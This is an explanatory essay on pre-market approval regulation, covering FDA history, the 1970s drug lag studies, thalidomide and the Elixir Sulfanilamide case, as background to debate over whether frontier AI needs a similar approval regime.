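# The costs of wrong approvals and wrong refusals: drug lag evidence and frontier AI

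## How approval before sale works, and the ways it can go wrong

Approval regulation requires a firm to test a new product and get a regulator's permission before selling it. The best-known example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether companies may sell new medicines. Dozens of other national and regional agencies do the same, and regulators of nuclear plants and aircraft have similar powers. A regulator can make the mistake of approving a product that does more harm than good, or of blocking, delaying or discouraging one that would have done more good than harm. Researchers have tried since the early 1970s to measure both kinds of mistake at the FDA, and they still disagree about which has done more harm.

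The dispute now extends to artificial intelligence. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time, and some observers fear that one could fail catastrophically. In 2023 Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, urged Congress to create something like the FDA for AI, and a range of libertarian organisations and writers quickly opposed the idea. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, complain that much of this debate has relied on vague metaphors. The details of the drug system matter for what follows.

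### A required test joined to a veto

Carpenter and Ezell of Harvard University define approval regulation by two features. The regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and then uses the test data to decide whether the firm may proceed. Many rules have only one of these features. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, required AI developers to report certain test results to the government but did not make release depend on the government's opinion of them. Many licences restrict who may enter a market without requiring any experiments.

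The two features strengthen each other. The regulator has a reason to check how a firm ran its trials because it will rely on the results, and the firm has a reason to run them the regulator's way because the regulator can veto the product at the end. "Approval power" here means that veto, the legal power to forbid a product until the regulator has judged it acceptable.

After-the-fact controls, such as lawsuits, reports of side effects, changes to warning labels, recalls and withdrawals, apply to products already in use. The FDA also has most of these tools, and Carpenter and Ezell note that its power to withdraw a drug makes an approval "reversible at least in fact". After-the-fact controls differ from an approval power in that they rely on ordinary users, rather than volunteers in a supervised trial, to reveal dangers. Those users are far more numerous and varied than any trial population,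 so they expose rarer harms.

The political scientist David Seidman's 1977 essay *The Politics of Policy Analysis* gives the standard argument against relying only on lawsuits and reputation to control drugs. Patients cannot judge a drug, so doctors choose for them. But doctors neither pay for the drug nor take it, they learn little from their own few cases, and they depend on the manufacturer for information. Injured patients found it hard to sue the makers of prescription drugs. As evidence that reputation was also too weak, Seidman points to Latin America, where the same industry faced looser rules and generally made broader claims for its drugs while disclosing fewer hazards. The comparison shows that firms told doctors less when they were not required to tell them more, but it does not show how many patients were harmed as a result.

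### The FDA's path, from 1938 to today

Congress outlined the present system in the *Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (1938). A company that wanted to sell a new drug across state lines had to file an application with its safety tests, the drug's composition, the manufacturing methods and the proposed label. The application took effect automatically on the sixtieth day unless the government postponed or refused it. The government could postpone the date to at most 180 days after filing. It could also refuse the application, after offering the company a hearing, if the tests were inadequate or failed to show safety, the manufacturing was poor, or there was too little information. In practice, according to *The Drug Regulation Act*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the FDA could extend the period by asking for further information.

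The 1938 law covered only safety. Officials considered whether a life-saving drug worked, since insulin is not "safe" by any dictionary definition, but Seidman explains that they could not demand evidence of effectiveness. They also had almost no control over trials, because the Act exempted drugs under investigation. A company could give experimental pills to doctors, who had no duty to tell patients what they were taking.

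Congress changed this in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, usually called the Kefauver-Harris amendments. It acted after thalidomide, a sedative that an FDA reviewer had kept off the American market, caused severe birth defects abroad. Companies now had to supply "substantial evidence" that a drug would do what its label claimed. Congress defined this as evidence from adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The FDA also began to supervise trials, and could order changes to a trial or end it. Companies had to submit animal results and a plan before testing a drug on people, and investigators had to obtain their subjects' consent in most cases.

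Congress also reversed the default, so that from 1962 no new drug could go on sale until the FDA had approved it. The economist Sam Peltzman, in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), describes this as the removal of the time limit on the agency's decisions. That was the effect, but the amendments still required the FDA to approve an application or offer the company a hearing within 180 days. They ended automatic clearance, as Clarke notes in *50 Years*, an FDA anniversary article. A slow review, which before 1962 risked letting a barely examined drug onto the market, now kept a possibly good drug off it.

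Drug applications grew much longer between 1938 and 1968. Seidman repeats figures from an official of the drug company Parke-Davis: 27 pages for a product in 1938, 430 pages for one in 1958, 12,370 pages for a contraceptive in 1962 and about 72,000 pages for the anaesthetic ketamine in 1968. The 1962 amendments cannot account for the whole increase, because these were different drugs and President Kennedy signed the amendments only in October of that year. Experimental standards were also rising.

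Today's process has more stages but follows the same logic. According to the chart in FDA's *Drug Approval Process*, a company first tests a compound on several animal species and then applies for permission to test it on people. The agency has 30 days to put the first human trial on hold, according to an FDA (2026) press release. Phase 1 typically involves 20 to 80 healthy volunteers and looks for side effects and for how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 involves hundreds of patients and gathers early evidence that the drug works, usually against a placebo or another treatment. Phase 3 involves thousands and studies different doses and populations. The company then files a marketing application, and the FDA takes up to 60 days to decide whether to accept it for review. Reviewers study the data and the label, inspectors visit the factory, and the agency either approves the drug or sends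 a letter explaining why it will not. After approval the company must keep sending safety reports. New risks usually lead to a changed label, sometimes to limits on use, and rarely to withdrawal.

The amount of proof that counts as "substantial" has changed, though the wording of the standard mostly has not. The FDA long expected two well-controlled trials. *One and Done*, a briefing by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reports that Congress had allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and that the agency's leaders announced in February 2026 that this would be the default. Under the later draft guidance, a company relying on a single trial will generally need to show that the trial is highly persuasive or that the confirmatory evidence is strong, according to Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Approvals based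 on one study were already common. Kaplan (2026), *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined novel drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that one was the most common number of supporting studies from 2017. Asking for less proof brings drugs to patients sooner, but it also raises the chance that some of them do not work.

### Four kinds of cost, and who bears them

A *false approval* allows the sale of a product whose harms exceed its benefits. Most of the harm falls on its users, who may be injured, waste money on something useless, or take a useless drug when a working one would have cured them. The nearest idea in drug statistics is a Type I error, in which a trial seems to show an effect that is not real. The two differ because a drug can work exactly as claimed and still do more harm than good.

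A *false refusal* blocks a product whose benefits exceed its harms. It hurts the patients the product would have helped and the company that paid to develop it. It resembles a Type II error, in which a trial misses a real effect. Seidman observes that the FDA must mostly either allow a drug for everyone or ban it entirely, so banning a drug that is dangerous for most people also denies it to the few whom a careful doctor could have treated safely. Some physicians have therefore argued that doctors should decide patient by patient, though Seidman remarks that doctors do not always exercise such care.

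When a regulator refuses a drug, nobody can be sure whether the refusal is wrong. *Ivonescimab's changing fortunes and the future of NSCLC trial design*, an opinion piece in the trade publication BioSpace, describes the FDA's recent refusal of the cancer drug ivonescimab for one group of lung cancer patients. The agency objected that the drug slowed the disease only modestly relative to its added toxicity, that it had not shown a statistically significant gain in survival, and that most of the evidence came from China. It recommended a new trial in several regions. The refusal will have kept a useful drug from patients in the meantime if that trial succeeds, or spared them a toxic drug of little use if it fails.

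*Delay cost* is the benefit lost while a good product waits for an approval that eventually comes. People who are ill during the wait bear it, and some of them die. Carpenter and Ezell stress that the main costs of this kind of regulation come from the experiments that precede the decision. This applies to time as well as money, since the trials would still take years even if the agency decided every application overnight. The FDA accepts that some of this time is wasted. It estimates in *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) that companies could save 6 to 12 months by submitting only the manufacturing data that a first human trial requires.

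*Deterrence loss* is the benefit lost when approval costs so much that firms never develop or submit a good product. Peltzman separates it from the direct effect of refusals: the 1962 law could reduce the number of new drugs by rejecting some and by making others too expensive to pursue. Patients with rare diseases are the most exposed, because sales to a small group may never cover the cost of trials. This loss is the hardest of the four to measure, because a drug nobody developed leaves no application to count and patients don't know they missed it.

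False approvals therefore attract more attention than the other three. Seidman calls therapeutic accidents dramatic, and an injured patient can usually name the drug. This attention pushes regulators towards refusal, but companies with pending applications press hard for approval, and Congress designed the 1962 procedures partly so that the FDA could resist them. Evidence is needed to determine which pressure is stronger.

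### What approval does besides refusing

Refusals account for a small part of the effect of requiring approval. A regulator usually sets a stricter standard than firms would set for themselves, so firms test more. Carpenter and Ezell add a longer-term motive. Drug companies earn most from their newest, patent-protected products, so even a profitable company depends on the regulator's goodwill for its next one.

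Weak candidates also drop out before anyone has to refuse them. FDA's *Drug Approval*, a teaching case, describes development as a funnel that starts with tens of thousands of potential drugs and narrows as studies reveal problems. Companies would have abandoned many of these anyway, since a drug that plainly fails is a poor investment. Outsiders see the same funnel whether a firm drops a useless compound or a good one with too small a market. Counting refusals therefore misses both the bad drugs that the approval requirement keeps off the market and the good ones it deters companies from developing, so researchers have had to use less direct methods.

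The remaining benefit is trust. Peltzman, whose study is the best-known attack on the 1962 law, makes this argument in a footnote. If many useless drugs were on sale, buyers would value an independent judge. A private judge could not easily charge everyone who benefits from its verdicts, and buyers would doubt those verdicts if the drug companies paid for them. A public regulator could do the job instead. Demand for new drugs might then rise by more than the cost of compliance, and regulation would lead to more new drugs. Peltzman found evidence of the opposite in his own data, but the mechanism is sound, and it matters most where buyers are least able to judge for themselves.

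### When to approve: the basic rule

The choice between approving and refusing has a simple arithmetic. Let p be the probability that a product will cause serious harm, B the benefit if it is safe, and L the loss if it is not. B and L must be in the same unit, for instance life-years, where one life-year is one year of one person's life. Refusal leaves things as they are and counts as zero. Approval brings B with probability 1 − p and costs L with probability p, so approving is better than refusing when

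(1 − p) × B − p × L > 0.

Moving the terms in p to the other side gives B > p × (B + L), and dividing by B + L gives the rule:

**approve when p < B / (B + L).**

The right-hand side is the approval threshold, the highest probability of serious harm at which approval is still the better choice. Suppose the benefit stays at 100 and only the possible loss changes.

| Benefit if safe (B) | Loss if harmful (L) | B / (B + L) | Approve if p is below |
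|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 / 200 | 50% |
| 100 | 900 | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 99,900 | 100 / 100,000 | 0.1% |

If a product has a 5% chance of causing a loss of 100 and otherwise yields a benefit of 100, approving it is worth 95 − 5 = 90 on average. With a loss of 900, approval is worth 95 − 45 = 50, and with a loss of 99,900, it is worth 95 − 4,995 = −4,900. Once the loss is much larger than the benefit, every tenfold increase in the loss cuts the highest acceptable probability of harm roughly tenfold.

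The rule treats the decision as final and immediate, but a real regulator can ask for another trial and accept the delay. It omits deterrence loss because it concerns a product already submitted for approval. It accounts for after-the-fact controls only through L, which is smaller if a withdrawal can cut the harm short. The rule also needs a value for p. Drug regulators can often estimate one because decades of experience have taught them where to look, such as in the liver. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do so for frontier AI, and they also warn against the shortcut of imagining the end of the world and choosing the strictest response. A huge L lowers the threshold but does not show that p is above it.

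How large has each kind of error been where regulators have held this power for decades? And what happens to the rule when L is enormous and irreversible?

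## Comparing countries and periods: the drug lag studies

In the 1970s, some researchers tried to measure the effect of approval by comparing the drugs doctors could prescribe in the United States and Britain. Others compared American drug launches before and after the 1962 law. Both methods require assuming what would have happened under looser rules, and the disputes that followed were mostly about that assumption.

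### Britain and the United States, 1962 to 1971

In 1972, William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, began comparing drug launches in the United States and Britain. Britain was a useful comparison because its doctors had similar training and its drug companies did a lot of research, but its rules were looser. Britain's Committee on Safety of Drugs reviewed new medicines from 1963, but companies cooperated voluntarily, and the law did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971. British officials also relied more on monitoring drugs after release.

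Wardell and Lasagna's *Regulation and Drug Development* (1975) gives the fullest account. It covers 180 drugs, in nine areas of medicine, that companies launched in one or both countries between 1962 and 1971. The book separates the drugs that both countries had by the end of 1971 from those that only one had. It then adds up "drug-years", counting one for each year in which doctors in one country could prescribe a drug that doctors in the other could not.

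| | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries, launched here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead, in years | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Drug-years of earlier availability | 120 | 59 |
| Drugs sold only here by the end of 1971 | 77 | 21 |
| Average time on sale by then, in years | 3.3 | 3.2 |
| Drug-years of exclusive availability | 256 | 68 |

Another 14 drugs arrived in both countries in the same year. Of the drugs that both countries had, Britain therefore got about twice as many first as America did, and it had nearly four times as many drugs that the other country lacked. Britain's lead was widest for heart and blood pressure medicines, diuretics, and respiratory and gastrointestinal drugs, where almost every drug sold in only one country was sold in Britain. In cancer chemotherapy, each country had about as many drugs that the other lacked, and the authors could not identify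 any as outstandingly good or bad.

A count gives a trivial drug the same weight as an important one, so Wardell and Lasagna also examined drugs individually. American doctors could get propranolol, which slows and steadies the heart, but the FDA approved it for angina only in 1973 and had still not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. Cromolyn sodium, which helps prevent asthma attacks, reached the United States five and a half years after Britain, and 55 other countries had it first. Ranking countries by when they got a drug can make a delay seem worse than it was. Lithium, for manic-depressive illness, reached the United States only a year after Britain, yet America was the fiftieth country to have it.

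Their boldest claim is that earlier introduction and official encouragement of a safer type of sleeping pill would have prevented very roughly 1,200 American deaths. Britain had a benzodiazepine sleeping pill, much safer in overdose than the barbiturates, five years before the United States did. Official American figures recorded 1,514 accidental deaths from sedatives and sleeping pills in 1966 and 1969 combined, which implies at least 3,700 over five years. Their estimate is a third of that total, because in New Zealand, where officials had recommended the new pills, one of them accounted for a third of all sleeping-pill use by 1971. They remark that a new drug that killed this many people would count as a major disaster, while nobody had noticed the deaths from not having one.

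The evidence for this is circumstantial, as they admit. The estimate assumes that American doctors would have switched as readily as New Zealand's, and that the patients who switched would have been as likely to poison themselves as those who did not. On the other hand, the American figures undercounted deaths. The estimate shows that the lack of a drug can cause many deaths, but it is not a reliable count of them.

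For other drugs, they asked specialists at British teaching hospitals what would happen to their patients if the drugs disappeared. The specialists thought that two-thirds of the angina patients on propranolol and similar drugs would have worse control of their pain, and that a fifth of the patients taking carbenoxolone, an ulcer drug, were avoiding surgery because of it. These are the opinions of doctors who had chosen to prescribe the drugs, and many pointed out that nobody knew how any angina drug affected survival. A parallel survey in Rochester found that the average doctor had heard of only 1.6 of the 12 drugs on a list. This is some evidence that false refusals create little pressure, since few doctors will complain about the absence of a drug they have never heard of.

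The authors weighed these gains against the harm from drugs that Britain had let in. They found few clear cases, mainly benziodarone and ibufenac, which they judged to have contributed negligibly to total drug toxicity. They concluded that the United States had lost more than it had gained by its caution. The hardest case for them is the sharp rise in British asthma deaths in the 1960s, which doctors attributed to overuse of inhalers. They set it aside because no new drug was responsible. But one explanation involved a high-strength form of an old drug that no company had applied to sell in the United States. If the expense of getting FDA approval helped to keep that product out, the deaths avoided should count as a benefit of regulation, just as the useful drugs that companies never submitted count as a loss.

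Some of the British lead might reflect British companies launching at home first. Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* (1977), avoided this problem by following only drugs discovered in American laboratories. Companies launched 57 of these in Britain between 1960 and 1962, and two-thirds had gone on sale in the United States in an earlier year. Of the 28 launched in Britain between 1972 and 1974, only eight had. Eighteen came to the United States later or had not yet arrived. Some of the absent drugs presumably arrived afterwards, so the latest figures overstate the British lead, but the share launched first in the United States had already dropped to less than half by 1963–65.

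The FDA's historical rule against accepting foreign trials as proof helps explain the shift. Companies that had tested a drug abroad usually had to test it again in America, so part of the lag came from how the agency applied the law rather than from the requirement that drugs work.

### What the 1962 law cost, according to Peltzman

Comparing launch dates does not put a value on the delay, and it misses drugs that nobody developed. Peltzman tried to value the whole loss, whatever its cause, by comparing American drugs from before and after 1962. He started with the number of new chemical entities, which are drugs made of a single compound not previously sold. Companies launched an average of 41.5 a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16.1 from 1963 to 1970.

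To estimate what would have happened without the law, he assumed that drug companies want a wider range of products when the market grows and stop adding to it once the range has caught up. He fitted an equation to the 15 years from 1948 to 1962:

new entities in a year = −2,990 + 471.4 × X + 45.6 × P − 0.672 × N

X and P measure the size of the market about two years earlier. X is the logarithm of the number of prescriptions sold outside hospitals, and P is the logarithm of spending on doctors' services. N is the number of new entities launched since 1945. The coefficient on N means that each year companies close about two-thirds of the gap between the range of drugs they want and the range they have. The equation accounts for 80% of the variation in those 15 years. For the years after 1962, it predicts about 41 new entities a year, about 25 more than companies launched. Peltzman attributes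 the entire difference to the law.

A smaller number of drugs is no loss if the missing ones were useless, so he next asked what buyers thought new drugs were worth. He compared 58 groups of similar medicines in which new entities had won at least 1% of prescriptions, 31 of them from 1960–62 and 27 from 1964–69. From these he estimated a demand curve for new drugs:

share of prescriptions = 0.3503 − 0.1871 × relative price − 0.0903 × A

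The relative price is the average price of a new drug divided by that of the older drugs in its group. A is 0 before the law and 1 after it, so the last term is the drop in demand at any given price. Consumer surplus, the value buyers get above what they pay, is the triangle between the demand line and the actual price.

Before the law, the line reaches a share of zero at a relative price of 1.872, while the average price was 1.199 and the average share 12.59%. Half of (1.872 − 1.199) × 0.1259 is about 0.042. Multiplying this by roughly $1.2 billion, the value of prescriptions in the relevant groups at 1970 levels, gives $51.9 million a year. The same calculation for the period after the law gives $9.9 million, a difference of $42.0 million a year for each year's new drugs. Because a drug remains useful after its first year, Peltzman treated the loss as permanent and divided by a 10% rate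 of return, which gives $420 million for every year the law was in force. That was about 8% of what Americans spent on prescriptions.

He then subtracted whatever the law saved by keeping useless drugs off the market. If doctors before 1962 had often fallen for exaggerated claims, they should have stopped prescribing many of the new drugs as they learned more about them. So he compared each drug's share of prescriptions one year and four years after launch. Drugs from 1960–62 held 8.3% of their markets at both points, at a slightly lower relative price by the fourth year. Drugs from after the law did not keep their shares much better. From the small difference between the two groups, he estimated waste of about $0.4 million in a drug's first year, against $43.0 million of genuine benefit. Projecting both into later years, he put the net loss at about $400 million a year, or $330 million if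 a drug's benefits last only 15 years.

He checked this against expert judgement. In the most informative test, he went through the American Medical Association's published evaluations and picked out every new drug that reviewers suggested might be ineffective or no better than a cheaper one. On deliberately pessimistic assumptions, spending on those drugs wasted $17.3 million a year before the law and $3.4 million after it. Capitalised at 10%, the saving is worth $139 million, or $56 million if doctors gradually abandon the bad drugs. Peltzman also found that fewer new drugs meant weaker price competition, which cost buyers about another $50 million. Combining these effects, he compared the law to a tax of 5% to 10% on drug purchases.

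Peltzman's result depends most on the assumption that the 1962 law caused the whole drop in demand for new drugs after it passed. The forecast of 41 drugs a year is used to justify that assumption, not to calculate the dollar figures. If other things caused half the drop, the $420 million would roughly halve. The conclusion that the law avoided little waste depends on a different assumption, that doctors discover within four years whether a drug works. Peltzman's other choices matter less. A simpler version of the demand curve cuts the yearly loss by about a third, but the law remains a net burden.

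The paper does not estimate the effect on drug safety, which Peltzman left to a longer study. He reports only that an analysis of unusually harmful and unusually beneficial drugs made the burden of the law heavier. Wardell and Lasagna repeat one of his figures, that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have cost 13,000 lives. That shows how much a delay to a great drug can cost, but nobody knows in advance which drugs will be great, and the figure does not say how often the law delayed one. (Casey Mulligan returned to Peltzman's approach in 2022, for generic drugs and Covid vaccines.)

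### How much of the fall the law caused

Launches were already falling before Congress acted. Companies introduced 63 new chemical entities in 1959 but only 27 in 1962, well below the 1959–62 average of 43.5. Measured from the 1962 level, the drop to 16.1 is about 11 drugs a year instead of 25. Peltzman answers that his equation reproduces the slump. He argues that companies had launched drugs faster than the market was growing, so they slowed down, and would have sped up again as it grew. This is plausible, since a similar cycle occurred around 1950. But he fitted the equation to those same 15 years, so its success in tracking them is weak evidence about the next eight. The equation also leaves out how hard new drugs were to discover.

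That omission mattered to Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s. He argued that the postwar boom had used up the easy discoveries and that further progress had to wait for better basic science. Grabowski's *Drug Regulation and Innovation* (1976) reports that Schmidt supported this with figures showing that launches had fallen since 1960 not only in the United States but also in England, France and West Germany, where Congress's 1962 law did not apply. The book's foreword responds that the United States introduced a little under half as many new drugs as the whole world before 1962, but little more than a fifth as many in the following decade. A shortage of easy discoveries should not have reduced introductions so much more in one country than in the rest.

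The economist Martin Baily had tried in 1972 to separate the two explanations by relating the number of new drugs per dollar of research to the 1962 law and to the number of drugs launched in recent years, his measure of used-up opportunities. Both seemed to matter. When Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas reran his equation with five more years of data in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), the effect of used-up opportunities was no longer distinguishable from zero. They took this as a sign that his measure was a bad one, and compared the United States with Britain instead.

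They reasoned that discoveries become known everywhere, so a shortage of good ideas should affect both countries. The caution that followed thalidomide and the arrival of more elaborate and expensive safety tests should also affect both, but the two countries had different laws. For each country, they counted the drugs that its laboratories discovered and companies then launched at home, and divided by its research spending about five years earlier.

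| Period | New drugs per $1 million of research, United States | New drugs per $1 million of research, Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. If the British fall reflects every cause except American regulation, regulation accounts for the remaining factor of two. A regression that assumes American productivity would otherwise have declined at the British rate of 15% a year gives a similar answer. In several versions of the analysis, the 1962 law raised the cost of each new drug by an estimated factor of 1.8 to 2.3, which would be more than a third of the total increase. The rest came from causes the two countries shared, which the study cannot separate.

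Higher costs also reduced the number of companies launching new drugs. Grabowski and Vernon found that 51 firms launched at least one new entity in 1957–61, but only 23 did in 1967–71. By then, the four largest companies accounted for nearly half of the sales of new drugs. Some of the missing drugs were presumably ones that smaller firms could no longer afford to pursue.

Britain is an imperfect control. British companies wanted to sell in America too, so American rules probably discouraged some British research, and Britain tightened its own rules a little in 1963. Grabowski and colleagues deliberately attributed both effects to causes other than regulation, so their estimate of the law's effect is too low. The spillover from American rules also weakens Schmidt's argument, because one would expect fewer new drugs worldwide if the largest market had become harder to enter.

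Other features of the study push the estimate up. The authors had British figures for only two years before 1962. They also treated the law as being in force for all of 1962, although the President signed it in October, so they counted part of the earlier slump as an effect of the law. One year out of 21 cannot explain a doubling in cost, but it makes the estimate less conservative than they intended. The sharp British decline after 1970 gives them some support, since Britain began in 1971 to require proof that drugs worked.

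On this evidence, Peltzman was wrong to attribute the whole fall to the law, though the law probably did considerable damage to drug research. If it caused between a third and a half of the fall, his $420 million loss shrinks to between $140 million and $210 million. This calculation crudely mixes two methods, but it brings the loss much closer to the $139 million of avoided waste in his most pessimistic expert estimate. Some of that waste would also have disappeared without the law, so its costs probably still exceeded its benefits, but by a much smaller margin than the comparison with a 5–10% tax implies.

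### Whether the missing drugs were good ones

Schmidt had earlier defended the FDA, saying in 1974 that companies had produced truly important drugs at a roughly constant rate for 22 years and that only minor ones had disappeared. Grabowski and colleagues replied that experts did not agree on which drugs were important, and that most academics' lists showed a decline. They also found that new entities launched in 1957–61 earned 20.0% of total drug sales by the end of that period, while those launched in 1967–71 earned 5.5%. If only unimportant drugs had disappeared, this share should have fallen less. Sales are a rough measure of medical value, however, since a drug that saves the lives of a few patients with a rare disease earns little.

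Peltzman went further and claimed that the law had not been selective at all, and that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have had much the same effect. His data are less clear. Of the 80 drugs from 1960–62 that the American Medical Association had evaluated, he classed 16, or 20%, as possibly ineffective or no better than a cheaper drug. Of the 94 from 1964–70, he classed nine, just under 10%, that way. The share in the worst group, drugs of doubtful effectiveness, fell from 10% to 2%. He set the difference aside because one that large would arise by chance nearly 7% of the time, more than the usual standard allows. The drop is still more consistent with a law that screened out some bad drugs than with a quota.

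Peltzman also left out the products that experts criticised most. Before 1962, companies launched about 300 new drugs a year besides new entities, most of them combinations of existing drugs. In 1963–70 they launched 94 a year. Peltzman assumed that these products gave buyers no net benefit, which he regarded as generous to the law, and he found that doctors went on prescribing them at a steady rate. He did not estimate the waste that experts would have seen in them, because he thought it too difficult to calculate, so his total omits any saving from reducing that waste.

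His test of whether doctors learn from experience has a similar weakness. Steady sales four years after launch might mean that a drug works, or that doctors cannot tell, since many illnesses get better without treatment and each doctor sees few cases. As evidence that doctors do learn, Peltzman notes that the 16 doubtful drugs from before the law lost market share at an average of 12.9% a year. At that rate they would still have had about two-thirds of their original share after four years, but his main calculation assumes that doctors had finished learning by then. The waste he measured from sales is therefore too low, and his estimate from expert opinion, though deliberately pessimistic, is safer to use.

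### Where the lag stands now

The lag between the United States and Europe has since reversed. Grabowski and colleagues used an average FDA approval time of 27 months for 1967 to 1974, up from seven months before 1962. From 1992 Congress let the agency charge companies fees to pay for faster reviews. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing and colleagues, 2012) compared drugs that American, European and Canadian regulators approved between 2001 and 2010. The FDA's median first review took 303 days, compared with 366 in Europe and 352 in Canada. The FDA was first to approve 64% of the 190 drugs also approved in Europe, and 86% of those also approved in Canada.

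Recent figures are consistent with this. By the FDA's count, about two-thirds of the novel drugs it approved in 2024 had not yet been approved in any other country.

Japan now has the more serious lag, and slow review is only part of the cause. In 2023 its health ministry counted more than 140 drugs that American or European regulators had approved but Japan's had not. For most of them, no company had begun development in Japan, so a faster review would not help the patients who need them.

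The reversal makes it hard to say that American patients get new drugs late by international standards, but they may still get them later than they should. The comparisons of the 1970s could show the delay caused by requiring formal proof that a drug was effective, because Britain did not yet require it. Every large market now does, and companies usually plan one set of major trials to satisfy several regulators at once. If producing that proof takes years longer than necessary, the drug is delayed everywhere, and comparing approval dates between countries will not reveal the delay.

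## Harms that approval stopped, and harms that it let through

Defenders of the FDA usually answer the drug lag studies with disasters that the approval process prevented, and critics respond with drugs that came too late. Much of the public argument relies on these cases, so it matters which rule, if any, determined the outcome of each.

### The elixir of 1937

In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against streptococcal infections that patients had taken safely as tablets and powder. The company's chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company's laboratory tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which no law required. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that Elixir Sulfanilamide killed more than 100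 people in 15 states that September and October, many of them children with sore throats. A few simple animal experiments or a search of the medical journals would have revealed the danger.

The FDA could not seize the elixir for being lethal, so it seized the stock for misbranding, because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the liquid contained alcohol. If the company had called it a "solution", the agency would have had no case. Almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for the bottles, and they recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. If the whole batch had killed at the same rate as those six gallons, more than 4,000 people would have died. That figure is too high, because doctors would have stopped prescribing the elixir as deaths rose, but the recall clearly saved many lives even under a weak law.

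A compulsory safety test would have saved almost everyone who died, and would have briefly delayed a better-tasting version of an existing drug. The case is not evidence for requiring proof of effectiveness, though, because sulfanilamide worked.

### Thalidomide and the law as it stood

The German company Chemie Grünenthal launched thalidomide in 1957, marketing it as a harmless sedative, and doctors in dozens of countries also gave it to pregnant women for nausea. About 10,000 children whose mothers had taken it were born with shortened or missing limbs and other defects.

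An American company, William S. Merrell, applied to sell thalidomide in September 1960. Smithsonian magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of ‘Thalidomide Babies’* recounts that Frances Kelsey, the FDA's medical reviewer, thought the clinical reports were too few and relied too much on doctors' testimonials. The application would have taken effect automatically after 60 days, so she repeatedly told the company that it was incomplete. Early in 1961 she learned that long-term users were suffering nerve damage, and she began to wonder what the drug might do to a foetus. Merrell had proposed it for insomnia in pregnant women but had no data on its safety in pregnancy. The company had still not satisfied her in November 1961, when news came that doctors in Germany and Australia had linked thalidomide to birth defects.

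Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market with powers that Congress had granted in 1938. The main new requirement of 1962, proof of effectiveness, would not have stopped thalidomide, because it worked as a sedative. The FDA's new control over trials was more relevant, because Merrell had supplied the drug for testing to more than 1,200 doctors, who gave it to as many as 20,000 patients, over 600 of them pregnant. The agency identified 17 American children with defects linked to the drug, according to FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations*.

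Some critics think thalidomide would have passed even under the later rules. *Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024) quotes two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who argued that the rodent strain needed to reveal the birth defects was not in common use and that the trials of the time were too small to show them.

Botting, in *The History of Thalidomide* (2002), gives good reason to doubt the point about animals. Nobody gave thalidomide to pregnant animals before people took it. Five months after its withdrawal, the British distributor's chief pharmacologist reported the same limb defects in rabbits, and British experts soon recommended testing every new drug on pregnant rabbits as well as on rats or mice. Botting is sure that those tests would have caught thalidomide, but the experts who designed them already knew what it did. *Are animal models predictive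 for humans?* adds the objection that any drug causes defects if the right animal gets it at the right time, so a bad result in rabbits would not have settled the matter. This objection is less persuasive for thalidomide than for most drugs, because the high dose used in the first rabbit experiments produced peak blood levels only about three times those in human patients, and a fifth of that dose had the same effect.

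The point about trials is stronger. William McBride, the Australian obstetrician who raised the alarm, saw severe defects in almost 20% of babies whose mothers had taken thalidomide in pregnancy, when about 1.5% of babies normally have a defect of any kind. A trial with 50 women in early pregnancy would have exposed the harm, but an ordinary trial of a sedative would have included very few of them.

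Americans escaped mostly because Kelsey took her time while patients in more than 40 other countries were already using thalidomide. Hooper and Henderson observe that a regulator who cares only about avoiding dangerous drugs can always delay and let foreigners discover the problems. That strategy fails if every country adopts it, and it doesn't protect the foreigners. Hooper and Henderson also repeat a former colleague's claim that Kelsey stalled because she had lost some of Merrell's papers. The claim is a second-hand recollection from decades later and does not explain why she wrote to the company accusing it of concealing the nerve damage.

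### The drugs that were already on sale

The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared for safety alone since 1938. The agency hired the National Academy of Sciences to review them, and from 1966 to 1969 thirty panels of six experts examined about 3,400 products with some 16,000 approved uses. They judged only 12% of the drugs effective for everything their makers claimed. After more trials, hearings and lawsuits, the FDA concluded by 1984 that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, and companies could no longer sell them.

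Roughly a thousand products without good evidence were still on sale in the late 1960s, some of them after more than 20 years, which counts against Peltzman's view that doctors soon stop prescribing drugs that do not work. But "ineffective" was a legal verdict, meaning that nobody had produced substantial evidence for the drug, and some of these drugs may have worked but earned too little to justify a trial. The review also counted products rather than prescriptions, so the third judged ineffective may have made up much less than a third of what patients took. Still, the review leaves little doubt that the old system made many false approvals, most of which wasted money and time rather than killing anyone.

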